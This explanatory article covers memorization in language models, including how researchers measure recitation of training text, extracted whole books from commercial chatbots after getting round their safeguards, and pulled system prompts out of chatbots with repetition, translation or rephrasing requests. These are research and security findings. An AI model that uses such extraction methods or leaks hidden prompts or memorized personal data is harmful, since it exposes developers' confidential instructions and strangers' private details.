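# Memorization in language models: leaked instructions, repeated-token inputs and recited answers

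## How a language model holds text: weights, context and training stages

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, facts and the usual shape of a recipe or a proof, but some is specific to particular texts. A model memorizes a training text when it stores the text closely enough to give it an unusually high probability and can sometimes output it again. Models are well known to memorize parts of their training data, as Barbero, Gu and colleagues note in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). Researchers define memorization in several ways when they measure it.

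Researchers have linked memorization to several faults in deployed systems. A chatbot may print text that looks like its confidential instructions but comes from its training. A model asked to repeat one word many times may stop and produce unrelated text, occasionally including a passage of training data. A model given a familiar puzzle with one detail changed may give the solution to the original. These faults are easy to misdiagnose because the output alone does not show where the words came from.

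### Tokens and decoding

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of them. Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from a group of Swiss institutions, has 131,072 entries in its text vocabulary, according to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*. Given a sequence, the model computes a score for every entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the probability that $v$ comes next is

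$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After "The grass is", the token "green" should get a high probability, "purple" a low one and "Tuesday" next to nothing.

To generate text, the software repeats this calculation. It picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that signals the end. The rule for picking each token is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw by dividing the scores before the softmax step. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely.

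Greedy decoding and sampling can give very different impressions of what a model has stored. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If every token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.6, greedy decoding outputs the passage every time, because no other token can be more probable at any step. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce it about once in 120 billion attempts. With a probability of 0.9 per token, sampling would produce the passage in roughly one attempt in 200, and with 0.99, in three out of five.

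Experimenters therefore choose a decoding method to suit the question. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) used greedy decoding so that any change in a model's answers would come from the intervention and not from chance. Barbero and colleagues sampled a million outputs at temperature 1 from one short opening to see the range of texts a model would produce.

### Weights and context

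A model can draw text from two places, its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that training has set. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model has 8 billion of them, and the larger has 70 billion. In ordinary use, the weights do not change while the model answers, and they are the same for every user. The context is all the text available to the model when it generates the next token. This includes the conversation so far, any instructions from the developer, documents pasted in by a user or fetched by a search tool, and the part of the answer already written. Apertus 1.5 accepts a context of up to 262,144 tokens.

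Changes to a model's weights can persist across sessions. But *Learning to Remember*, a 2026 survey of memory mechanisms, describes the internal states that a model computes from its context as short-term or session-level memory, which need not persist from one interaction to the next. A developer can remove a sentence from the context before the next conversation. If the sentence is in the weights, deleting the original document does not remove it, because the model no longer uses the document.

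*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how text in the context reaches the answer. A model consists of several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the sequence. A mechanism called attention lets the state at a position draw on the states at earlier positions but not on later ones. The model produces the next token from the final layer's state at the last position.

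The arithmetic of attention is short. In the notation of Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, the model multiplies the state at position $i$ by one matrix to get a query $q_i$, and multiplies the state at each position $j$ by two further matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

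$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)$$

where $d'$ is the length of the query. Position $i$ then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. A close match between query and key gives a large share, and this is how a booking code near the top of a long email can raise the score of the same code at the end of the sequence. Since the shares add up to one, a position has to spend its whole allowance even when nothing before it is relevant, and in practice an early token, usually the first, soaks up a disproportionate part (an attention sink).

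The matrices in this calculation are part of the weights, so the model also uses its weights to copy text from the context. The distinction between weights and context is about where the particular words were before the model output them.

A model's weights and its context sometimes conflict. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested such conflicts in small open models of 3 to 8 billion weights. The prompts stated that grass is purple and asked for its colour, and the study compared the models' scores for twelve colour words. Whether a model followed the context depended mostly on how the false claim was worded. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed the context on 90 percent of prompts that called the claim definite and 14 percent of those that called it an unverified rumour.

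A model that follows the context still holds what is in its weights. Farahani and colleagues chose questions that three models of 1 to 2 billion weights could answer correctly, then gave the models false statements that bore directly on those questions. The models almost never gave the correct answer. The researchers then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal states at the position of the false answer. On one set of questions, this restored the correct answer in 66 percent of cases for Gemma2-2B, but in only 25 percent for the smallest of the three models. A much weaker intervention was enough to push a model the other way, from recall towards copying.

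### Pretraining and post-training

Training software sets a model's weights by repeatedly running the model on text, checking the probability it gave to each token that came next, and slightly adjusting the weights to raise that probability. This procedure does not distinguish between learning a rule and memorizing a passage, since both raise the probability of the correct token.

Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full sequence for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, scientific papers and code. A second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of data chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and question answering. A third used 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, to train it to handle long documents.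 These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and training usually updates the weights using only the answer's tokens. Preference training makes the better of two candidate answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards good ones, such as those that get a calculation right. The datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, Barbero and colleagues count 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning, against 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text.

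Post-training data contain instructions, example prompts and sometimes guidelines for behaviour. These instructions can leave traces in the weights, and they can look exactly like the instructions a developer places in the context. Training stages can also overlap. For example, the Olmo 3 team included instruction data in midtraining to prepare the model for later training.

### The system prompt and the chat template

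A language model receives the separate messages in a chat window as one continuous sequence of tokens, with markers where each turn opens and closes. Suppose a garden centre runs a chatbot, and a customer asks when to prune roses. The sequence begins with a marker for the start of the text. The system's turn follows, containing the garden centre's instruction, perhaps "Answer questions about plants. Do not discuss supplier discounts". Next, the user's turn contains the customer's question. The sequence ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces a closing marker, and the software shows the customer the answer. When the customer writes again, the model receives the whole sequence again with the new message added.

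The garden centre's two sentences are the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places in the context before the user's first message. The markers make up the chat template. They are special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for a structural purpose and have no ordinary meaning, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A system prompt need not be written with the conversation in mind. For example, the software for the model Dream-7B inserts a default line that describes the model as a helpful assistant, according to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

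The customer does not see the system prompt, but the model receives it as text in the context like any other. Developers commonly train models to give system instructions priority over what users write, though Barbero and colleagues point out that other researchers have questioned how well this works. On a closed service, the company's software adds the template's markers, but anyone who downloads an open model can arrange them as they like.

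Chat models still predict text on both sides of a conversation. When Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, gave chat models only the part of the template that comes before a user's message, the models wrote the user's message themselves. The researchers collected 4 million such instructions with matching answers.

Developers usually introduce the template's special tokens only in post-training. When the Olmo 3 team tried adding them earlier, in midtraining data, the base model began to emit them in its answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer parse the answers. The developers of the Laguna models, however, introduced their chat tokens in midtraining, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Barbero and colleagues suspect that when the tokens appear only in post-training, the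 model learns to associate them with post-training data, so the tokens alone make it more likely to output that data.

### Copied, recited and invented text

Text in a model's output can be copied, recited or invented. Copied text comes from the context, as when a traveller pastes in a confirmation email and asks for the booking code, and the model returns it. Recited text reproduces a training text, exactly or nearly, from the weights, as when a user asks for the first verse of a national anthem without supplying any of it. Invented text is fluent but reproduces no particular source, as when a user asks for a village bakery's opening hours and the model gives a timetable that no website has published. Farahani and colleagues note that models are prone to this kind of error when a question concerns something rare or ambiguous.

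"Invented" text can be true, because the term refers only to the wording. For example, a model can correctly explain in new words why leaves are green, drawing facts from its weights without reciting any document.

An output can also combine recited text with text the model made up. Barbero and colleagues show a multiple-choice question, generated by OLMo 2, that asks for the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$. The calculation, the correct answer of 5184 and a garbled line of working match an example from the model's post-training data almost symbol for symbol. The four wrong options do not match that example, and the model apparently made them up.

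The harm depends on which text the model outputs and where that text came from. Training data has contained names, email addresses and credit card numbers, and a model that recites them exposes people who may never have used it. A confidential system prompt is in the context of every conversation, so any user may try to get the model to copy it. If the supposed prompt was actually recited from training data or invented, the developer may waste effort guarding an instruction that never leaked, and reading the output isn't enough to tell these cases apart. A model can also recite the solution to a familiar problem instead of solving the one it was given. This reveals no secret, but the reader gets orderly, confident steps towards the answer to a different question. A developer can stop a secret from being copied by removing it from the system prompt, but that doesn't protect a stranger whose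 phone number is stored in the weights, or a patient whose symptoms differ from the textbook case in the one detail the model missed.

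## What counts as memorization and how it is measured

To show that a model has recited a text, a researcher has to match the output to a training text and rule out other explanations for the match. People often confuse memorization with extraction. A model has memorized a piece of training text if its weights hold that text in some form, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Extraction happens when the model outputs the memorized text. A model can hold a text that no known prompt brings out, so a failed extraction does not show that the text is absent from the weights.

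### Discoverable and extractable memorization

In the standard test, researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (the suffix). If it does, the memorization is called discoverable. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure in research papers and in the reports that companies publish with new models. The tester needs a copy of the training text, or at least a strong suspicion about what the training data contained.

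An outside attacker usually has no such copy, so in 2023 Nasr and colleagues proposed a second notion, extractable memorization. A model has extractably memorized a training text $x$ if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model output $x$. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition deliberately allows any prompt, even one unrelated to the text. One example is a request to repeat a single word, which drew training data out of ChatGPT.

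Suppose the training data includes a clinic's old newsletter with a receptionist's phone number. Prompting the model with the exact sentence before the number might make it output the number, which would then be discoverable. But someone without the newsletter is unlikely to write that sentence, so the risk of a stranger getting the number depends on whether some other prompt also works.

### Probabilistic extraction

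In their simplest form, both tests look at one output and give a yes or a no. Chat services usually sample their answers, however, and users can ask again. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, set out a measure that Hayes and colleagues introduced in 2025 to allow for this. Let $p$ be the probability that one sample reproduces the suffix exactly. The probability that $n$ independent samples all miss is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success reaches a target $P$ when

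$$1-(1-p)^n \geq P, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n \geq \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If the probability $p$ that a single sample contains the text is 0.01, a tester needs 299 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A hundred samples would give only a 63 percent chance. When $p$ is small, a 95 percent chance requires about $3/p$ samples, or about three million for a one-in-a-million text.

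Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of sampling a known passage without drawing any samples. They feed in the passage and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. Sampling may almost never produce a passage that greedy decoding outputs every time. It can also produce passages that greedy decoding misses. For example, if 49 tokens of a passage are almost certain and the remaining one has a probability of 0.4, but another token has 0.5 at that position, greedy decoding never produces the passage, while at least one of six samples probably will.

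### Near-verbatim and semantic matches

An exact-match test counts an output as a failure if even one comma differs from the original. Near-verbatim tests accept any output within a set distance $\epsilon$ of the original, such as five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. The probabilistic criterion still applies, but $p$ is now the probability that one sample falls within that distance. This probability is hard to compute because it is a sum over all the near variants of the passage, and a 50-token passage has an enormous number of them, so researchers compute a lower bound instead.

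Ahmed and colleagues use near-verbatim recall to measure memorization of whole books. They find the blocks of text that an output shares with the book, allowing for small differences. They then discard short matches and divide the number of matched words by the number of words in the book.

Semantic memorization covers outputs that keep the content of a training text but change much of its wording. It is difficult to measure. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers mostly use simple measures of the distance between texts and allow only small differences, partly because a measure of similar meaning tends to pick up generalization as well as memorization. For example, a model that explains photosynthesis much as a certain textbook does may have learned the explanation from hundreds of sources. Barbero and colleagues did compare meanings, matching outputs with post-training data by using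 embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content).

### When a match is evidence

An output can match a training text without being memorized, because any good model of English could predict the words or because the prompt supplied them. Researchers have usually guarded against coincidental matches by requiring a minimum length, conventionally 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at roughly 37 words.

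Cooper and colleagues go further in their July 2026 paper and call for a comparison every time. They run the same procedure on training texts and on similar texts from outside the training data. A model cannot have memorized a text if neither that text nor a near copy appeared in training, so the outside texts show how high a score predictability alone can produce. A training text has to score higher than that before anyone can claim that the model memorized it.

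A deliberately absurd test shows why measuring memorization requires a comparison with text the model wasn't trained on. The prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. OLMo 2 32B Instruct returned 70.1 percent of 3,000 training passages exactly, and 70.6 percent of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from after its training cutoff. The model was copying from the prompt in both cases, but without the second result, the first could be mistaken for memorization on a huge scale.

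For a large set of texts, the comparison becomes a statistical test. The score of a text is the probability that the model generates it under a fixed procedure. The researchers score $N$ control texts, $W_1$ to $W_N$, from outside the training data. For a candidate $s$ they then compute

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \geq \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". A small value means that hardly any control scored as high as the candidate. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 percent, the candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control score. This guarantee depends on well-matched controls, which should share the candidates' source, format and length. A candidate that falls short may still be in the weights, since another prompt might have given it a higher score.

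Cooper and colleagues applied the test to Wikipedia passages and the base model OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. When they asked for a 10-token suffix, greedy decoding reproduced the suffix for 7.54 percent of 5,000 training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84 percent, about a quarter as high. Asking for a 50-token suffix gave a lower rate but much stronger evidence of memorization. The model reproduced the suffix for 0.74 percent of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04 percent, which came from a single control that turned out to be contaminated with training text.

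The same reasoning works for a single book, with less certainty. The researchers paired each of four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They scored every 50-token stretch of each book, given the 50 tokens before it. After removing quotations from older works (*Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven"), they used the highest score in the later book as the threshold for the earlier one.

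The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one stretch of the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, cleared its threshold, so the method does not simply flag every book in the training data. But each threshold is based on only one control book, and the method has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

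Much of this memorized text is too improbable for any user to extract. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ samples for a 95 percent chance of appearing once. At a thousand queries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 samples, the researchers could expect to obtain 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 percent if they allowed small differences.

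Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorization. The text must clear the threshold from a matched comparison, and a fixed procedure must produce it with near certainty within a stated number of queries.

### Prompts that leak the target

A prompt can reveal the target text without explicitly asking the model to repeat it. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model has memorized a text if a computer search can find a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model output it. Cooper and colleagues tried this method on Llama 2 13B, with a slightly relaxed criterion for success. The search succeeded for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt it found for Brunson's remark contained several of his own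 words. Success with this method therefore does not prove that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

Leakage is also central to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study by Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on books by one author, then tested them on other books that were probably in the models' earlier training data. They reported that a fine-tuned model could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper published a critique after prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases asked about using the study as evidence.

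The disputed figure comes from a generous count. For each excerpt of a few hundred words, the prompt contained a detailed summary about half as long, with events in their original order. The model wrote 100 versions of the excerpt. Any run of five or more words in these versions that also appeared anywhere in the book counted as memorized.

Cooper illustrates the problem with an invented scene in which a character called Oscar puts two cups on the table and waits for the kettle. The summary mentions Oscar, the cups and the kettle. If the model writes "two cups on the table", those five words count towards the total, even though a model that had never seen the book could easily have written them. The study removed five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but this misses phrases that the model reassembles from words scattered through the summary.

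The study did not run the procedure on books from outside the training data, so it is impossible to tell how much of its figure reflects memorization and how much is coincidence. For some of the books, the models also produced unbroken passages of hundreds of words, which Cooper does accept as genuine extraction.

### What raises memorization

Two studies from 2022 are usually cited on what makes a model more likely to recite a text, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) summarizes both. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that the rate at which a model regenerates a sequence is strongly related to the number of times the sequence occurs in the training data. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization increases with duplication, model size and prompt length.

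All three effects make intuitive sense. Each extra copy of a passage gives training another chance to raise that passage's probability. A larger model has more weights in which to store details. A longer prompt narrows down which text the model might be continuing. Thousands of documents contain the words "the tenant shall", but a 50-token passage from a lease may appear in only one.

The effect of repetition is hard to isolate in existing training data, because texts that occur often also tend to differ from rare ones in other ways. In an audit dated November 2026, Noor and colleagues controlled the number of copies. They fine-tuned four small models of roughly 1 to 2 billion weights on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether that address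 or number appeared in the output.

Extraction rose steeply with repetition, but the number of copies needed varied widely between models. Gemma-2-2B produced 46.9 percent of the values that occurred 5 times and 88.1 percent of those that occurred 10 times. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rates were 16.4 percent at 5 copies, 64.4 percent at 10 and 94.7 percent at 20. Gemma-3-1B's rate stayed near zero up to 10 copies, then rose to 7.7 percent at 20 and 61.7 percent at 50. VaultGemma-1B, which was pretrained with a privacy-protecting method, reached 45.8 percent at 50 copies. Three of these models are about the same size, so size alone cannot explain the differences.

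Different values appeared at each level, so some may simply have been easier to learn. To check this, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 values at five levels of repetition. Average extraction was zero with one copy, 36 percent with 5, 90 percent with 10 and 98 percent with 50. Email addresses and phone numbers are much shorter than 50 tokens, so a model might guess some of them from the surrounding text. But if the model could have guessed these values, it should have produced some of them at the lowest level too.

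These numbers do not directly give a safe number of copies. Training went through the data three times, so a value with 10 copies appeared 30 times. The models were small, and fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. The attacker also knew the exact text that preceded each value.

In the audit, Noor and colleagues also tested whether common statistical signs of memorization could predict extraction, meaning which training values a model would output. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, a measure based on the probability the model gave to each value scored 0.69. A stronger method for detecting training data scored only 0.54, although it had scored above 0.96 at detection for several models in a related experiment. An auditor who knows that a record influenced a model still has to test whether the model will output it.

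How a model generates text also affects how often it reproduces training text. Luo and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. These models reproduced training text more often when they filled in fewer tokens per step. Given the same prefixes, they leaked considerably less personal information than conventional models.

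### Whether models recite without an attack

Most of these tests measure capacity, which is how much a model can recite when someone tries to make it. Propensity is how much it recites when nobody is trying. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the two in three base models: the 7-billion-weight Comma; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text; and the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. The training data of all three is public, so the researchers could search it for every output.

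To measure capacity, the researchers gave the models the first 50 tokens of training documents. To measure propensity, they used everyday sentences, sentences from unseen sources close to the training data, a single common word, or no prompt. Before the propensity tests, they removed any sentence that occurred in the training data, because it would have acted as a real prefix from a training document. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences, 826 appeared word for word in Olmo 3's training data, so a short match is weak evidence of memorization.

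The researchers counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data. Prompts taken from the start of training-data passages produced such matches in 9.0 to 13.6 percent of outputs, depending on the model and the collection searched. Everyday sentences produced them in 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs, and sentences closer to the training data in 1.4 to 2.8 percent. Repeated attempts raise the risk, as expected under the probabilistic criterion. In ten attempts, 3.3 to 7.2 percent of the everyday sentences produced at least one match.

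With no prompt, the pattern changed. The figure for Olmo 3 was 41.4 percent, far above its result with training-data prefixes. The researchers summarize such comparisons with a propensity score,

$$\text{PM} = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

where $f_p$ is the rate of recitation in a setting without an attack and $f_c$ is the rate with training-data prefixes. A score of 0.5 means that the two rates are equal. Olmo 3 scored 0.82 without a prompt, while scores after ordinary sentences were between 0.04 and 0.22 across the models.

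Most of the text recited without a prompt was harmless boilerplate. The researchers examined 100 matched Olmo 3 outputs and found that 72 were coding exercises or other code. About half of the matched Comma outputs were software licences and code. Duplication in the training data does not explain all of the recitation. Comma recited passages that occur only once in the training data in 6.6 percent of outputs without a prompt and 5.1 percent of outputs prompted with training-data prefixes.

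These findings may not carry over to chat assistants. The study tested only base models, and post-training can make a model more or less likely to recite. People also rarely send an empty prompt, but they do mention book titles and authors, which the study did not test.

### Books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether commercial systems would produce whole books despite safeguards against reciting protected text. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Near-verbatim recall of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 95.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for Grok 3 and 4.0 percent for GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers had to circumvent safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two.

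These were the best results from settings that differed between systems, so they do not rank the systems by risk. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books in the study recovered 10 percent or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two in the public domain. By the end of November 2025, the model was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface.

The companies have not published their training data, so the researchers could not check whether it included the books and had to infer this from the outputs. They supplied no more than a sentence or two from the start of each book and counted only long, nearly exact passages. Coincidence or skill at imitating an author's style could not plausibly produce whole chapters in the right order. The remaining explanation is that the text was in the training data and the model memorized it.

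The argument is strong when a model reproduces a novel almost in full, and it weakens as the passages get shorter. It also doesn't establish where the model learned the text, since a model could have learned a famous book from a complete copy, from several copies or partly from passages quoted across the web.

### Whether extraction proves storage

Researchers and lawyers disagree about what extracting a text from a model shows about its weights. Haviv and colleagues argued in February 2026 that extraction does not prove that the weights store the text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, reply that extraction is evidence that the weights encode the text in some form.

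The two sides partly disagree about the word "store". Lemley and Cooper accept that a model does not keep books the way a database does. Its weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data. In their account, a model has memorized a work when those relationships are strong enough for it to generate the work. Someone who uses "store" only for saved files can accept all the experimental results and still deny that the model stores the work.

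Two 2025 papers, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Morris and colleagues, reported that models can complete, word for word, texts that were not in their training data, which would make a match poor evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues answer that neither group had removed near copies of its test passages from the training data. A model may complete a line of the United States Constitution because it trained on a slightly different version of that line.

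The matched comparisons give the best evidence on this point. Llama 3.1 70B assigns some passages of *The Da Vinci Code* a probability many orders of magnitude higher than anything in a later novel by the same author. The prompt contains only the preceding 50 tokens in both cases, so prompt length and the author's style cannot explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that training on those passages left information specific to them in the weights. The comparison does not show what form that information takes.

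Cooper co-wrote the first-principles paper, the study of commercial models and the article with Lemley, so these sources are not independent of one another. Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in several copyright cases.

How a model stores a text matters in law, because making or downloading a model that contains a copy of a book may infringe copyright even if nobody ever prompts it to recite the book. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data. US courts had not yet decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote, but Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward. Under that test, the 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* that can be extracted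 within 100,000 samples would matter far more than the 68.5 percent that the model has memorized.

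## System-prompt leakage: copying hidden text out of the context

System-prompt leakage usually means that a model copies the developer's instructions from its context into an answer. For example, a garden centre's chatbot would leak its prompt if it showed a customer the prompt's sentence about supplier discounts.

Researchers also count disclosures that change the wording as leakage. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) defines leakage as the disclosure of the system prompt or of information embedded in it, such as a password or a policy. *I've Decided to Leak* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes translated, encoded and rephrased versions, since a translation still exposes a company's confidential instructions.

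Companies often treat system prompts as intellectual property, because a chatbot's performance can depend heavily on its instructions. Some prompts also contain passwords or access keys, although OWASP, which publishes security guidance, warns developers not to treat a system prompt as secret. A leaked prompt can also help with further attacks. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt may state when the model refuses a request and what the exceptions are, and an attacker can then write a request that fits an exception.

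### Why developers cannot remove copying

Most useful work with documents involves copying from the context. A model that corrects the spelling in a report has to return most of the report unchanged, and a model that translates a letter has to carry over its names, dates and amounts. System prompts also often contain text that users are supposed to see, such as a shop's opening hours. A model that could not repeat its context could do none of this, so developers need one that copies some parts on request and withholds others.

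Keeping the system prompt hidden is hard because only the chat template separates it from the user's message. Serpa and colleagues describe the template's labels as conventions that don't correspond to a separate compartment in the model. Models learn to prioritize the developer's instructions, but this can fail when a request doesn't look like the attacks used in training. For example, a request to translate or tidy up earlier text looks like everyday office work.

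### Leaks in the hosting chain

A system prompt can also reach outsiders without the model outputting any of it. From July to November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and links, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. No legitimate system would use these fakes, so any attempt to use one meant somebody had seen the prompt.

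The researchers found evidence of exposed data at at least three providers. In the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred fake keys to Amazon's cloud service, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Resellers on one AI marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging. One of the fake links ended up in a company's internal chat in China.

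In these leaks, hosts, resellers or intruders obtained the text on its way to or from the model, so a model that refused every request for its prompt would not have prevented them. A developer whose secret turns up elsewhere therefore has to check the hosting chain before concluding that the model leaked it.

### The RepeatLeakage experiment

People who extract a prompt from somebody else's chatbot usually can't check whether it's genuine, because the developer has little reason to confirm a leak. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in the model's behaviour. In *RepeatLeakage*, they argued that if a model repeats text by drawing on its context rather than stored knowledge, the text it returns when asked to repeat its prompt is probably genuine.

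They compared repetition with factual recall in three open chat models. In a recall task, the model was supposed to continue a sentence such as "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The matching repetition task put an instruction to repeat before the same sentence. They scored recall by the probability of the correct answer and repetition by the probability that the model would begin with the sentence's first token. They drew 100 items from each of two collections of factual questions and put every item through three kinds of run.

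In the normal run, the model processed the text unaltered. In the contaminated run, the researchers added random noise to the list of numbers that represents a noun, such as "France", when it enters the model. They did this for each noun in turn and averaged the scores. In the restored run, they kept the noise but replaced the noun's internal state at one layer with the state saved from the normal run. They restored each layer separately and averaged again. The saved state included information that earlier layers had added from the weights, so restoring it should improve the score on a task that needs this information and make little difference to one that does not.

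These are the scores for the collection written as unfinished statements:

| Model | Task | Normal | Contaminated | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Recall | 0.923 | 0.404 | 0.628 |
| Llama-3-8B | Repetition | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.718 |
| Phi-3-Small | Recall | 0.945 | 0.661 | 0.800 |
| Phi-3-Small | Repetition | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Qwen2-7B | Recall | 0.904 | 0.400 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2-7B | Repetition | 0.917 | 0.953 | 0.951 |

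Noise badly damaged recall, and restoring one layer partly reversed the damage. Repetition hardly changed. The other collection, written as questions, showed the same pattern, except that Qwen2's repetition score rose from 0.53 to 0.71 when the researchers added noise. They think repeating the question and answering it had been competing responses, and that the noise made answering less likely.

Peng and colleagues conclude that repetition relies on the context. They are very probably right, but the contrast between their repetition and recall results is weaker evidence for this than it looks in the table. The repetition score covered only the first token of the sentence, and the researchers deliberately never added noise to that token. A model could score well by starting with "The", however much noise was added to "France". In the recall task, the noise also removed part of the question,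 so recall would have suffered wherever the answer was stored. A more direct test would change the word to be repeated and check whether the output changed with it.

Cooper and colleagues' test is more convincing on this point because they had OLMo 2 repeat recent Wikipedia passages, which the model can only have taken from the prompt.

Even so, this argument does not authenticate a prompt extracted from an unknown system, because it assumes that the model is repeating something. A model asked for its instructions might instead produce text typical of such instructions. The leakage tests that Peng and colleagues ran always included a real prompt or conversation to repeat, so the results do not show how often a model makes one up when there is none. The researchers also report extracting system prompts from the ChatGPT website. They had no original to compare against and relied on the argument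 about repetition, so the text could have been recited or invented.

### Leak rates for known prompts

Leak rates are easier to interpret when researchers write or choose the system prompt themselves. Peng and colleagues gave the three open models 90 prompts from a public collection of leaked instructions for customised chatbots. They measured how similar each output was to the original with BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning as well as wording. A single request recovered the prompt almost completely in 69 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model, and failed in 7 to 9 percent. Older handwritten requests from two other research groups recovered it almost completely in only 2 to 44 percent of cases.

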